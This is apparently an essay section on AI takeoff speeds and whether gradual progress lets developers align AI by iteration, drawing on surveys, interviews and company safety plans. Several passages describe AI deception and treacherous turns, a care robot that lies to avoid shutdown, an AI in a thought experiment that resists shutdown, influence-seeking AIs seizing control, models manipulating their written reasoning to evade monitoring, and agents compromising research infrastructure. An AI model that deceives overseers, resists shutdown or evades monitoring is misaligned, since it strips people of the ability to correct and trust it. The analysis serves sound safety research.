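The philosopher William MacAskill said on a podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's case, and that the newer arguments shared little with it except the conclusion. This would be a bad sign, because people who keep a conclusion after abandoning their reasons may simply be attached to it.

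Sammy Martin, who wrote a long analysis of the takeoff debate in 2020, said that confidence in a jump had fallen but the basic assumptions remained. He thought the old argument showed that an AI better than people at everything relevant, including AI research, would improve extremely quickly. Christiano accepted this and said that people working on alignment roughly agreed. They disagreed about how much AI would already have changed the world by then.

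Martin's answer removes most of the suspicion, but the assumption that weakened is also the one that matters most for iteration.

### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute as Bostrom, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had found the classic AI risk arguments quite convincing when he first met them, but now had a number of doubts (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*).

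One of Garfinkel's doubts was about the sudden jump in what he called the "brain in the box" scenario, where a single, very general AI appears in a world much like today's. He described an alternative in which AI can do more tasks each year while individual systems gradually become more general and more independent. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and many other very capable systems will exist alongside it. People should by then have met the main safety problems in milder forms. He did not think this would guarantee a solution, because people can see a problem coming and still handle it badly, as they have with climate change. But he thought people were much better off having seen climate change coming than if they had woken up one day to a completely different climate.

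Garfinkel's other doubts had little to do with speed. One classic argument is that most of the goals an AI could have would lead it to do harm, so a powerful AI will probably have a harmful goal. Garfinkel replied that most possible designs for an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane had a hundred windows, only about one arrangement in 10³⁰ would have them all closed, but engineers choose that one every time. We can learn little from counting possible designs unless we also know how people pick among them. He added that machine learning already produces behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify, such as recognising faces, and asked why it could not also produce an AI that understands human preferences. This is a good reason to expect AI to understand what people want, but a weaker reason to expect it to act on that understanding.

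Garfinkel found some of the newer arguments more plausible, but many consisted of only a couple of blog posts, and he would not have advised people to spend millions of dollars or change careers on that basis alone. He still supported more work on AI safety. He had lost confidence in the old case for catastrophe, but he had not found a strong case that gradual progress would be safe.

### The 2020 survey of AI risk researchers

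The best numbers on specialists come from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world. The survey called this scenario "Superintelligence".
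- Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people lose control once the AIs are capable enough.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI contributes to a catastrophic war.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". The "Superintelligence" scenario, the closest to foom, had therefore become one of several that specialists took about equally seriously. But individuals disagreed widely. The middle half of respondents gave "Superintelligence" between 5% and 20%, and at least one gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

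In the same survey, 69% of respondents (about 52 people, if all 75 answered) said they had lowered their estimates for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is the strongest evidence that individuals changed their minds, but it does not show that they had come to doubt a fast takeoff. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that respondents might have come to think that other catastrophes were more likely to happen first. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years.

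Suppose a researcher once gave a 10% chance to catastrophe from a single fast-growing AI and 2.5% to all other AI catastrophes combined. The single-AI scenario would account for 80% of the total risk. If the researcher later learned about other dangers and raised their combined chance to 15%, that scenario would account for only 40%, even though the researcher thought it as likely as before. The scenario also combines several claims, so a respondent might have lowered their estimate of it after deciding that many AIs would share power, while still expecting all of them to improve very quickly. People may also misremember what they believed years earlier.

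### AI researchers in general

Surveys of the wider field show almost no movement. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 213 and 232 people answered each of these questions in 2016, between 339 and 386 in 2022, and between 281 and 299 in 2023. The median answers were:

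| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress has sped up dramatically 2 years later | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years later | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans 2 years later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years later | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

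The argument in the last row was that if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A median can stay stable even when respondents disagree widely, as they did about this argument in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 12% of respondents thought it quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely.

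These questions don't distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's, because both could agree that progress might become ten times as fast within five years. But the answers suggest that the wider field did not shift as specialists did. The median AI researcher gave the fastest outcome in the table only a 10% chance before Christiano wrote his essay, and still did five years after it.

### Surveys and opinions since 2025

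More recent surveys are about how much AI will speed up AI research, which is also a different question from whether progress will jump. METR (2025), a group that tests AI capabilities, asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train AI with improvements in method. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they supposed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The groups were tiny, and the pace of progress could triple without any jump.

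The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked with METR on that study, surveyed a larger panel in late 2025. The survey was motivated by AI-driven growth, but it covered indicators such as coding scores, hiring and data centres. The results give a reason to distrust expert forecasts of AI's speed. In the survey report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

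Interviews bear more directly on continuity. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Some saw a clear, continuous path to AI that automates AI research, while others expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly took the first view, while academics were more divided and more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive growth. So researchers who expected steady progress up to automation often also took the possibility of an explosion afterwards seriously.

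By late 2026, a very fast takeoff was again a mainstream concern. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark all co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They describe an intelligence explosion as a possible break with the "rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years". They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about eighteen months if AI did all AI research, returns stayed near their historical level and nothing else held progress back. That acceleration would be extremely fast, but it would not be a leap by a single system.

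The introduction to *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) describes belief in a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists. It uses these terms for any takeoff in which AI gets better at improving itself, so the believers would include many people who expect a continuous takeoff. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive in 2027, because AI was already speeding up research. These people may have changed their minds about dates and speed without returning to the view that one system will leap far ahead of its predecessors.

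### What caused the shift?

The 2018 essays changed some minds, because readers said so and named the passages that persuaded them. But a handful of comments cannot show how much of the wider shift in views the essays caused. In 2008, the main defender of the gradual view was Hanson, who expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain copying, which made his version seem less relevant. In the 2018 essays, Christiano offered a version that suited the AI people were building.

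The success of deep learning is a plausible rival explanation. Researchers were getting large gains by training bigger neural networks on more data, which did not resemble a program rewriting its own code. Martin thought people talked less about recursive self-improvement because ordinary training now seemed capable of producing AI far better than people. That makes self-improvement less important as a route to a sudden jump, but progress could still be abrupt without it. Yudkowsky cited the rapid improvement of Go programs as an example of fast gains without self-improvement.

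GPT-3 also pushed opinion in both directions. Yudkowsky took it as some evidence for a view like Christiano's, while Sempere took it as a reason to think a jump more likely. It came out in 2020, so it cannot explain why readers changed their minds in 2018, although earlier successes of deep learning could have prepared them to agree with Christiano. Clarke and colleagues ran their survey only a few months after GPT-3's release, and its published results cannot be used to separate the effect of the essays from that of the technology.

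Opinion in a field can also change because new people join it. Suppose 70 of 100 specialists expect a jump, and 200 newcomers arrive, of whom 40 expect one. The share who expect a jump falls from 70% to 37%, though nobody has changed their mind. One commenter on Adamczewski's analysis similarly suggested that people who worried mainly about misuse had probably existed in 2010, but that the community concerned with AI risk had since come to include them. If many newcomers came from mainstream AI research, where the median estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff was already low, they would have lowered the average estimate.

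The arrival of newcomers cannot explain why 69% of respondents reported lowering their own estimates, since each was comparing a present view with a past one. It could still explain much of the change in what the field published. Checking this would require answers grouped by the year each person joined the field, which the published results do not include.

It is even harder to show that expecting gradual progress made people think alignment easier. Clarke and colleagues asked which catastrophe was most likely if one occurred, so their results cannot show whether respondents had come to think catastrophe less likely overall. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 57% called alignment harder than other problems in AI, although the median researcher thought a very fast takeoff unlikely. Garfinkel became more doubtful that AI capabilities would jump suddenly and that alignment would be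 hard, but he gave separate reasons for each. Rohin Shah is a clearer case because he named gradual progress among his reasons for optimism.

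## How did gradual progress come to support a more moderate view?

Shah made an early argument that gradual progress could make AI safer. In August 2019, as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, he told AI Impacts that AI systems would probably fail in minor ways before any could cause human extinction, and that researchers would learn from these failures. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) lists this as his most important reason for optimism. He would expect doom if AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week.

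Gradual progress does not make AI safe by itself. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Before anyone builds an AI that could cause a catastrophe, developers will have weaker AIs that resemble it in the ways that matter for safety.
2. The faults of the weaker AIs will show, and people will recognise them.
3. Developers will be able to remove the causes of those faults as well as the symptoms.
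4. The corrections will still work in the next, more capable AI, or developers will be able to adapt them in time.
5. Nobody who can build a dangerous AI will skip this work.

Continuity largely establishes the first premise, because every system then has a close predecessor. It also helps with the fourth, since each correction has to extend only a little further than the last. People's ability to see and remove the faults depends much less on continuity than on how well they can inspect an AI and how deep its faults go. Whether everybody does the work depends on companies and governments. All of this also takes time, and a continuous takeoff can be over in months.

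Small steps are safer than a leap only if developers learn from them. Suppose AI reaches superintelligence in twenty generations, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 33%. If the lessons from each generation halve the risk from the next, the total falls to about 4%. Continuity alone doesn't imply that the risk will fall this way, so the argument also depends on its other premises.

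### How much of Shah's optimism depended on gradual progress?

Shah's best-known estimate is a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more. In the conversation, he first said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he said this felt far too confident for someone who could not predict the future. The estimate covers only the risk from AIs that pursue goals people did not intend, so it leaves out misuse, war and other dangers.

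For a sudden takeoff, he guessed a 70% chance of doom, perhaps more. He trusted this number less than his others because he found such a world hard to picture. The two estimates fit together only if he thought a sudden takeoff unlikely. If he had given it more than about 14%, sudden takeoffs alone would have accounted for more than his total risk of 10%. If he gave it 5%, the risk in a gradual takeoff comes to about 7%. Here is what happens if someone accepts those figures of 70% and 7% but disagrees about how likely a sudden takeoff is:

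| Chance of a sudden takeoff | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 54% |

Someone who agreed with Shah about everything except whether progress would be gradual could therefore think catastrophe about four times as likely as he did. The numbers are very rough, but they show how much his moderate view depended on expecting gradual progress.

Gradual progress also supported most of Shah's other reasons. In a newsletter issue about the AI Impacts interviews, he wrote that AIs up to about ten times as intelligent as people would probably still think in concepts people could understand. That would make them easier to oversee, and they could then help oversee stronger ones. He also saw little reason for developers to race, because going slightly faster would gain a developer slightly more power but raise the chance of killing everyone, including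 the developer. He said both arguments would be quite weak if takeoff were discontinuous.

Shah's remaining argument did not depend on whether progress was gradual. In the classic argument for danger, an AI has a goal and a separate, very powerful ability to plan, so a small mistake in the goal is disastrous. AIs trained with the methods of 2019 looked to Shah more like bundles of habits that happened to earn rewards. He said this made him less confident in the classic argument but did not show that such AIs would be safe.

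### The other interviews

AI Impacts also interviewed Christiano, Hanson, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020) reported that all five interviewees seemed to expect progress without a jump. Shah, Gleave and Christiano each mentioned that people would probably fix problems as they came up. AI Impacts had chosen the five because they were relatively optimistic, so the interviews show how optimists reasoned but can't be used to estimate how common optimism was.

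Gleave thought AI was advancing through more computing power, with few fundamental insights, so he saw little reason to expect a jump. He gave about a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests, where any design without a mathematical foundation is unsafe. He expected hundreds of times more people to work on the problem as powerful AI came closer. But he thought AI researchers were almost obsessed with flashy results, and he trusted them less than aircraft engineers to build reliable systems. He noted that even in aviation, the first versions of new systems have accidents.

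Besides foom, Hanson questioned the newer arguments for danger. Many people now described AI risk as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to serve your interests instead of their own. Hanson said economists had found that the losses from such problems are limited, even when the agent is smarter than the employer. Shah agreed with most of what Hanson said but found this claim very hard to believe, and neither he nor others who had looked found many papers supporting it.

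Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut this to 5%. Unlike the five premises, which all have to hold, his argument listed several "saving throws", any one of which would prevent disaster: there might be no serious problem, people might solve it with modest effort, or they might agree not to build dangerous AIs. If each had an independent 50% chance, all three would fail only 12.5% of the time, so a moderate overall estimate doesn't require great confidence in iteration. But the chances are not really independent, because the first two both fail if alignment is very hard.

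Christiano also argued that few things can each cut the value of the future by 10%, since otherwise there would be almost no expected value left. A reader of the newsletter objected that this shows where the value lies, not what is likely. Someone falling from a ninety-storey building can hope to survive mainly if there is a net below, but there probably isn't one. The objection seems right, so the saving throws are the better support for his estimate.

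Bergal noticed that few of the reasons she heard were technical. Whether AI researchers will stop to repair a faulty system or patch it and carry on is as much a question for economists and sociologists as for computer scientists. She thought this question was one of two main disagreements with MIRI, along with how fast and continuous progress would be. Shah said that historical studies of how people had handled new technologies could change his mind about how researchers would respond.

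### Will developers see the faults and remove them?

The AI Impacts interviewers asked Shah about an AI whose attempts at deception look like ordinary mistakes. He agreed that if misaligned AI caused extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier AI doing so. He thought somebody would notice that an AI had left out information it clearly possessed, and would investigate. He admitted he had no particular argument to rule out the alternative.

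Christiano said that seeing a real AI carry out a treacherous turn, without catastrophic results, could make him more pessimistic. An early failure like this would be bad news about how AIs behave, but it would also give developers something to study. Optimism based on iteration depends on developers being able to see such failures if they happen.

Researchers may notice a fault without being able to remove it. One reader of Shah's newsletter argued that machine learning researchers usually try random fixes until something seems to work. His example was generative adversarial networks, a method that produced much sharper artificial images than its rivals. Researchers took some time to notice that these networks left out whole classes of the images they were trained on, and later remedies only reduced the problem. Shah replied that most users wanted a few attractive pictures and did not care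 about the missing ones, and that anyone who did care could use another method. He expected researchers to be more careful when mistakes had serious consequences.

The reader then cited the official report on an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. The software could not reliably tell dangerous situations from safe ones, so the developers had made the car hold back from evasive action even after it detected an imminent collision. Shah guessed that they had known this was risky and thought it worthwhile, and he accepted the case as evidence against his view. Another reader, in support of Shah's view, pointed out that Google and DeepMind had been very cautious when they introduced an AI to control the cooling of data centres.

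A commenter on Adamczewski's analysis pointed out that early misalignment might be obvious but hard to fix, while the AI remained "aligned enough" to be worth using. The commenter still expected people to cope, but this was mostly a general faith in humanity, and the commenter wanted a specific account of how they would.

Shah's own example shows how this could happen. He thought companies had been right to keep using AI systems that treated some groups unfairly while researchers worked on the problem, because the benefits outweighed the harm. By the same reasoning, a company would keep using a misaligned AI as long as its present faults did little damage. But this ignores the damage the same faults could do in a much more capable successor. Gradual progress makes this mistake easier to make, because each new system is only slightly more dangerous than one people already accept.

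Developers might also fix each fault but still be using the wrong method. Another reader imagined the whole field adopting a method in which an AI learns what people want by cooperating with them. The method works well at first, but it has a deep flaw that gets worse as the AI becomes more capable. Over a couple of years its failures multiply, and people realise too late that they should have developed a different approach, which would take many years of research. Shah agreed that this could happen without any jump. He said such cases were why his estimate was 90% and not 95% or 99%.

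His answer to the general problem was that alignment methods at first need to work only for AIs about as intelligent as people. Researchers could then improve the methods as AI improved, with AIs helping them. This is a good reason not to demand a perfect solution in advance. But the plan fails if methods that work at human level cannot be extended to more intelligent AIs, so some research on alternatives is worthwhile even for people who are confident that progress will be gradual.

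It is also unclear how easily research could fix such a flaw. Christiano thought that clearly stated problems about algorithms usually either get solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible. He therefore took the lack of a solution to alignment as weak evidence that it was hard. Shah doubted that alignment was this kind of problem, because people still described it with vague ideas such as what an AI is "trying" to do. He thought it might therefore take longer to solve.

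### Would a warning come in time?

Even a visible fault may not frighten people enough to change what they do. The reader who criticised random fixes thought AI researchers would become cautious only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He argued that an AI capable of causing one would be almost capable of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe. The time between those two levels of capability would be short, and it might pass without a disaster.

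The invented laboratory from the first section shows how short that time could be. Suppose an AI could cause a Chernobyl-sized accident from a score of 250 and irreparable harm from 300. If scores rose by 25% a month, they would go from 250 to 300 in about twenty-five days. Even though progress would be continuous, there would hardly be time to investigate an accident before AI could cause irreparable harm.

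Shah thought a much smaller accident would be enough. He imagined a care robot that claims all its patients are well to avoid being shut down, until a patient dies and people discover the lie. A reader replied that something similar had already happened when a healthcare algorithm with a badly chosen objective misdirected extra care for many patients. Shah had not heard of the case. He said people would take the danger seriously if they believed AGI was near and an AI had caused harm while knowing that its developers did not want this.

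One participant in the discussion summarised Shah's view as "Assuming no foom, we'll be able to iterate, and that's probably enough." Shah accepted this and added that powerful AIs might not pursue goals at all, and that early evidence of a problem would help people agree to delay dangerous systems. The participant broadly agreed that iteration would probably work without foom. The two disagreed about alignment mainly because they disagreed about takeoff, with the participant expecting early AGI to gain at least some decisive strategic advantage.

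### Christiano's gradual catastrophes

Although Christiano had done more than anyone to make the case for a slow takeoff, he still worried about how it would end. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, he described two ways that AI could bring disaster without one system suddenly taking over. He wrote that fast progress would make both worse, but that he was scared even if people had several years.

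In the first, people gradually lose control because AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can more easily find a good way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than a way to help him work out whether he should, because it is easy to check how he voted. An AI that police use to reduce crime might learn to reduce only the number of crimes that people report. At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to find the problems too, and that AI also learns to satisfy whatever they can measure.

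This is a serious problem for iteration, because developers need some way to tell whether a new version is better. If their measure is wrong, they will improve the AI's score while making the real outcome worse. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Wealth and reported satisfaction could keep rising for years, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

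In the second, training produces some AIs that want influence for its own sake. They do well in training because that helps them gain influence, so favouring AIs that seem harmless would not remove them. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such AIs. He found it reassuring that training changes an AI gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending to have them. But he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking AIs would appear by default.

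For a while, such AIs would mostly be useful, with an occasional dramatic failure. Eventually society would depend on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might set off the first failures, which would lead to others. Each AI would then have more to gain from seizing influence than from continuing to cooperate. The result could be as sudden as foom, even though AI had improved slowly.

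Christiano also saw that successful iteration could remove warnings that people need. If developers are good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to convince everybody that a much larger effort is necessary. Participants in the newsletter discussion had worried that people would ignore early faults or patch over them. In Christiano's scenario, developers fix the faults properly but are less prepared for a serious failure as a result.

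In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared handing work over to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. At some point people could no longer reverse the decision, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to. Gradual progress makes it harder for one system to take over because it narrows the gap between the best AI and its rivals, but it does not narrow the gap between AIs and people.

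A slow takeoff may even make one part of the problem harder. A reader commenting on *Takeoff speeds* argued that after a fast takeoff, an aligned AI would face only human opposition and would just have to prevent anyone from building an unaligned one. After a slow takeoff, it might have to compete with unaligned AIs already in use while staying safe. If safety slows its growth even a little, the disadvantage compounds. If an aligned AI and an unaligned rival start with equal resources, and the aligned AI's grow by 20% a year while the rival's grow by 25%, the aligned AI will have less than half as much as its rival after twenty years.

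Christiano agreed that neither slow nor fast takeoff was strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, and he doubted that either kind of plan would do well in a messy real situation. He preferred plans that would work in several situations. He was therefore moderate about the chance of catastrophe, but did not think gradual progress was simply good news.

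### How the argument became company policy

By 2023, OpenAI had made iteration part of its official strategy. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company would release weaker versions of the technology to reduce "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It also says OpenAI believes a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. But it predicts that even a takeoff that starts slowly will probably be quick in its final stages, when the most dangerous systems would appear and developers would have the least time to study them.

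OpenAI also cited the value of a slow takeoff as a reason to build AGI soon. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two people outside the company reconstructed its reasoning. By their account, if developers wait, the world will accumulate computing power that nobody is using to train advanced AI (an overhang). When somebody does use it, AI could improve very suddenly. Building AGI early would avoid this, and would happen while there were only a few leading laboratories, which might agree to slow down at critical moments. Each generation of AI could also help align the next, as GPT-5 might help align GPT-6.

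The argument depends on time during a takeoff being worth more than time before it. One reader guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the takeoff by about three months, because computing power would keep growing during the pause. By that estimate, pausing is worthwhile only if a month of safety research with the later systems is worth less than two months with today's. Another reader thought a month with the later systems would be worth ten with today's, in which case the pause would not be worthwhile.

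Another objection was that a company cannot choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines the speed, but it can certainly bring AGI closer. The two outsiders largely accepted this. They did not fully believe the case they had reconstructed, and said the part they understood least was how hard alignment is. This is a large gap, because extra months with powerful AI are valuable only if researchers can use them to make it safer.

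In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. In that case, all it could do was practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which was its stated reason for initially withholding the language model GPT-2. Because it now expected continuous progress, it concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

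Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the new statement inclined OpenAI to release its models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Continuous progress gives developers a reason to learn from each system, but it does not justify that standard. Developers can often learn through internal tests or a limited release, and they may discover a danger only after it is too late to withdraw the system.

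In its statement, OpenAI also warns against assuming "alignment by default" and calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, which casts doubt on whether corrections carry over. MIRI replied that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relied on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, whose lead author is Rohin Shah, develops much of what he said in 2019. It assumes that progress will be approximately continuous, though it could still be very fast in calendar time. According to a summary of the plan, *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, AI would therefore have to speed up safety work as well, so that developers could still deal with new problems as they arose. The plan depends on developers having AIs they can trust with safety research before progress becomes too fast for people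 to keep up with.

By September 2026, OpenAI sounded less confident. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Pachocki expected the next few years to bring "capability jumps" at least as large as the recent ones. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

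One of Pachocki's main worries was that developers might no longer be able to see their models' faults. OpenAI had relied heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. This was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models were better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it out. If each generation is harder to inspect than the last, developers will see less at each of the many chances that gradual progress gives them to look for faults. Pachocki still wanted to work on alignment step by step, with AIs helping, but he also wanted laboratories to slow down and governments to coordinate.

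### Does anyone skip the fixing?

Gradual progress gives developers less reason to race, because there is less to win. Shah saw no point at which one country or company could declare victory, and he would have been surprised if the first human-level AI gave its owner anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. He also expected developers to hold back if they all knew that building AGI carried a substantial risk of destroying the world.

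One reader feared that AI would become as politically divisive as climate change, with companies making huge profits and experts disagreeing about the danger. Shah answered that climate change does little personal harm to the heads of energy companies, while an AI catastrophe would kill the people who built the AI. This gives them a strong motive to be careful, but only if they believe in the danger. He also said conversations with AI governance researchers the previous week had made him less optimistic about avoiding a race.

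A gradual takeoff will probably involve more developers, and all of them have to be careful. If each has an independent 95% chance of doing the necessary work, the chance that all of them do it is 86% with three developers and 36% with twenty. Stronger regulation could improve those odds. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* argues that society will give the danger something close to the attention it deserves, and cites President Biden's executive order on AI safety as a clear sign. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it was weak evidence of a lasting commitment.

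There is better evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop to fix a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and spent two weeks strengthening safeguards before resuming reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the newest models it planned to release. In August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

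In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI devoted to this kind of work on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers shifted computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2%. A company may find it easier to stop work on a dangerous model if it can use its computers for something else, but its other models will keep improving while it looks for a solution.

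## Why did the remaining pessimists not become more hopeful?

Pessimists answer the argument from gradual progress in two ways. Some still expect a sudden jump, so they reject the argument's premise. Others think people would fail to align superintelligence even if it arrived gradually. Yudkowsky holds both views. The two views should be assessed separately because years of steady progress would be evidence against the first but would hardly affect the second.

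### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that some team's AI would eventually start to work well in areas far outside its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. Soares called this a "sharp left turn". He expected the AI's capabilities to carry over to the new areas but its alignment to break down.

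He thought recursive self-improvement was one way it could happen, but not the only way. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they far outdo other animals, for example in how fast and high they can fly.

Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue goals that their operators describe in English. The AIs also let certain characters remove them from a game, which stands in for accepting a shutdown, and they answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one AI becomes generally capable. Its habits of accurate thinking still work in new situations, but its willingness to be shut down does not last, because a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals.

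Soares expected this difference because he thought many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think. Arithmetic works the same way for apples as for money, and an AI that gets it wrong will do badly at both. Nothing comparable pulls an AI towards its developers' goals, since better thinking helps it with almost any goal. Soares compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and gave them appetites for food and sex that helped them do so. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

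Soares saw alignment as a normal scientific problem, perhaps somewhat trickier than most, of a kind that people had solved many times, and he complained that many people thought he considered it extraordinarily hard. He was happy to call an AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he was not asking for proof of safety. He thought people would probably have to solve alignment before they had much experience with general AI, but he did not think this alone made the problem hopeless. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on what he saw as the hard parts, and because he expected most people to see the need for that work only when it was too late.

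Soares also tried to say in advance what would change his mind. Good answers to moral questions would not persuade him much, because he expected AIs to get better at such tests before the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him, and so could AIs that passed certain levels of ability without a turn, though he could not say which levels. He admitted that this was inconvenient, because sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late.

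### Does evolution predict a sharp turn?

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied that the sudden rise of humans had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and natural selection changes their genes only once a generation. By Pope's rough count, a brain that makes two small adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, for every one that natural selection makes. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, keeping even a tiny share of this learning was enough to transform them. If one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

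AI developers have no similar wasted learning to recover, because they already spend most of their computing power on training itself and keep the result. Pope thought a fast takeoff was still possible if AIs did AI research or sought out their own new training data. But he expected these processes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and pointed out that developers can experiment with both beforehand.

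He also expected alignment methods to keep working after such advances. He listed eight methods and eleven recent improvements in capability, and expected no disastrous conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, developers can still train a model on people's ratings of its answers after they find a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

Pope also drew a different lesson from people's use of condoms. Soares treated humanity as a system that evolution trained in one environment and that misbehaved in another. Pope answered that each human brain learns from scratch in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs. The difference between them is weak evidence about whether a single AI will abandon what it learned in training.

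Pope's explanation accounts for the human leap without assuming that intelligence generally tends to arrive suddenly. It also strengthens Christiano's older reply about chimpanzees by identifying what evolution was wasting. But Soares also argues, without relying on evolution, that accurate thinking is useful in every situation while loyalty to developers is useful only in some. In a later dispute, Bensinger said that evolution only illustrates how complicated the link is between what training rewards and what a mind ends up wanting. Pope's 88 combinations are some evidence that the link holds over small steps. However, they all involve AIs too weak to gain much from resisting their developers, and Soares had said that this kind of evidence would not reassure him.

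Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn how to make AI safe, reviewed both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AIs and how much the AIs will do on their own. An AI that learns mostly from examples its developers have checked has fewer chances to drift than one that teaches itself for months. Byrnes remained mostly pessimistic, and he expects a jump for reasons of his own.

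### A new kind of AI

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that language models have a long series of predecessors and successors, but he doesn't think the series leads to superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of AI that works more like a brain and rapidly overtakes language models, which he guessed was 5 to 25 years away. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

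Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its wrinkled outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning system that starts with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building a brain fit in a rather small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple, very general learning method exists and that nobody has found it yet.

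His estimates for the new kind of AI are very different from what people expect of language models:

- Developers could train it to human level on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that they used for language models in 2022.
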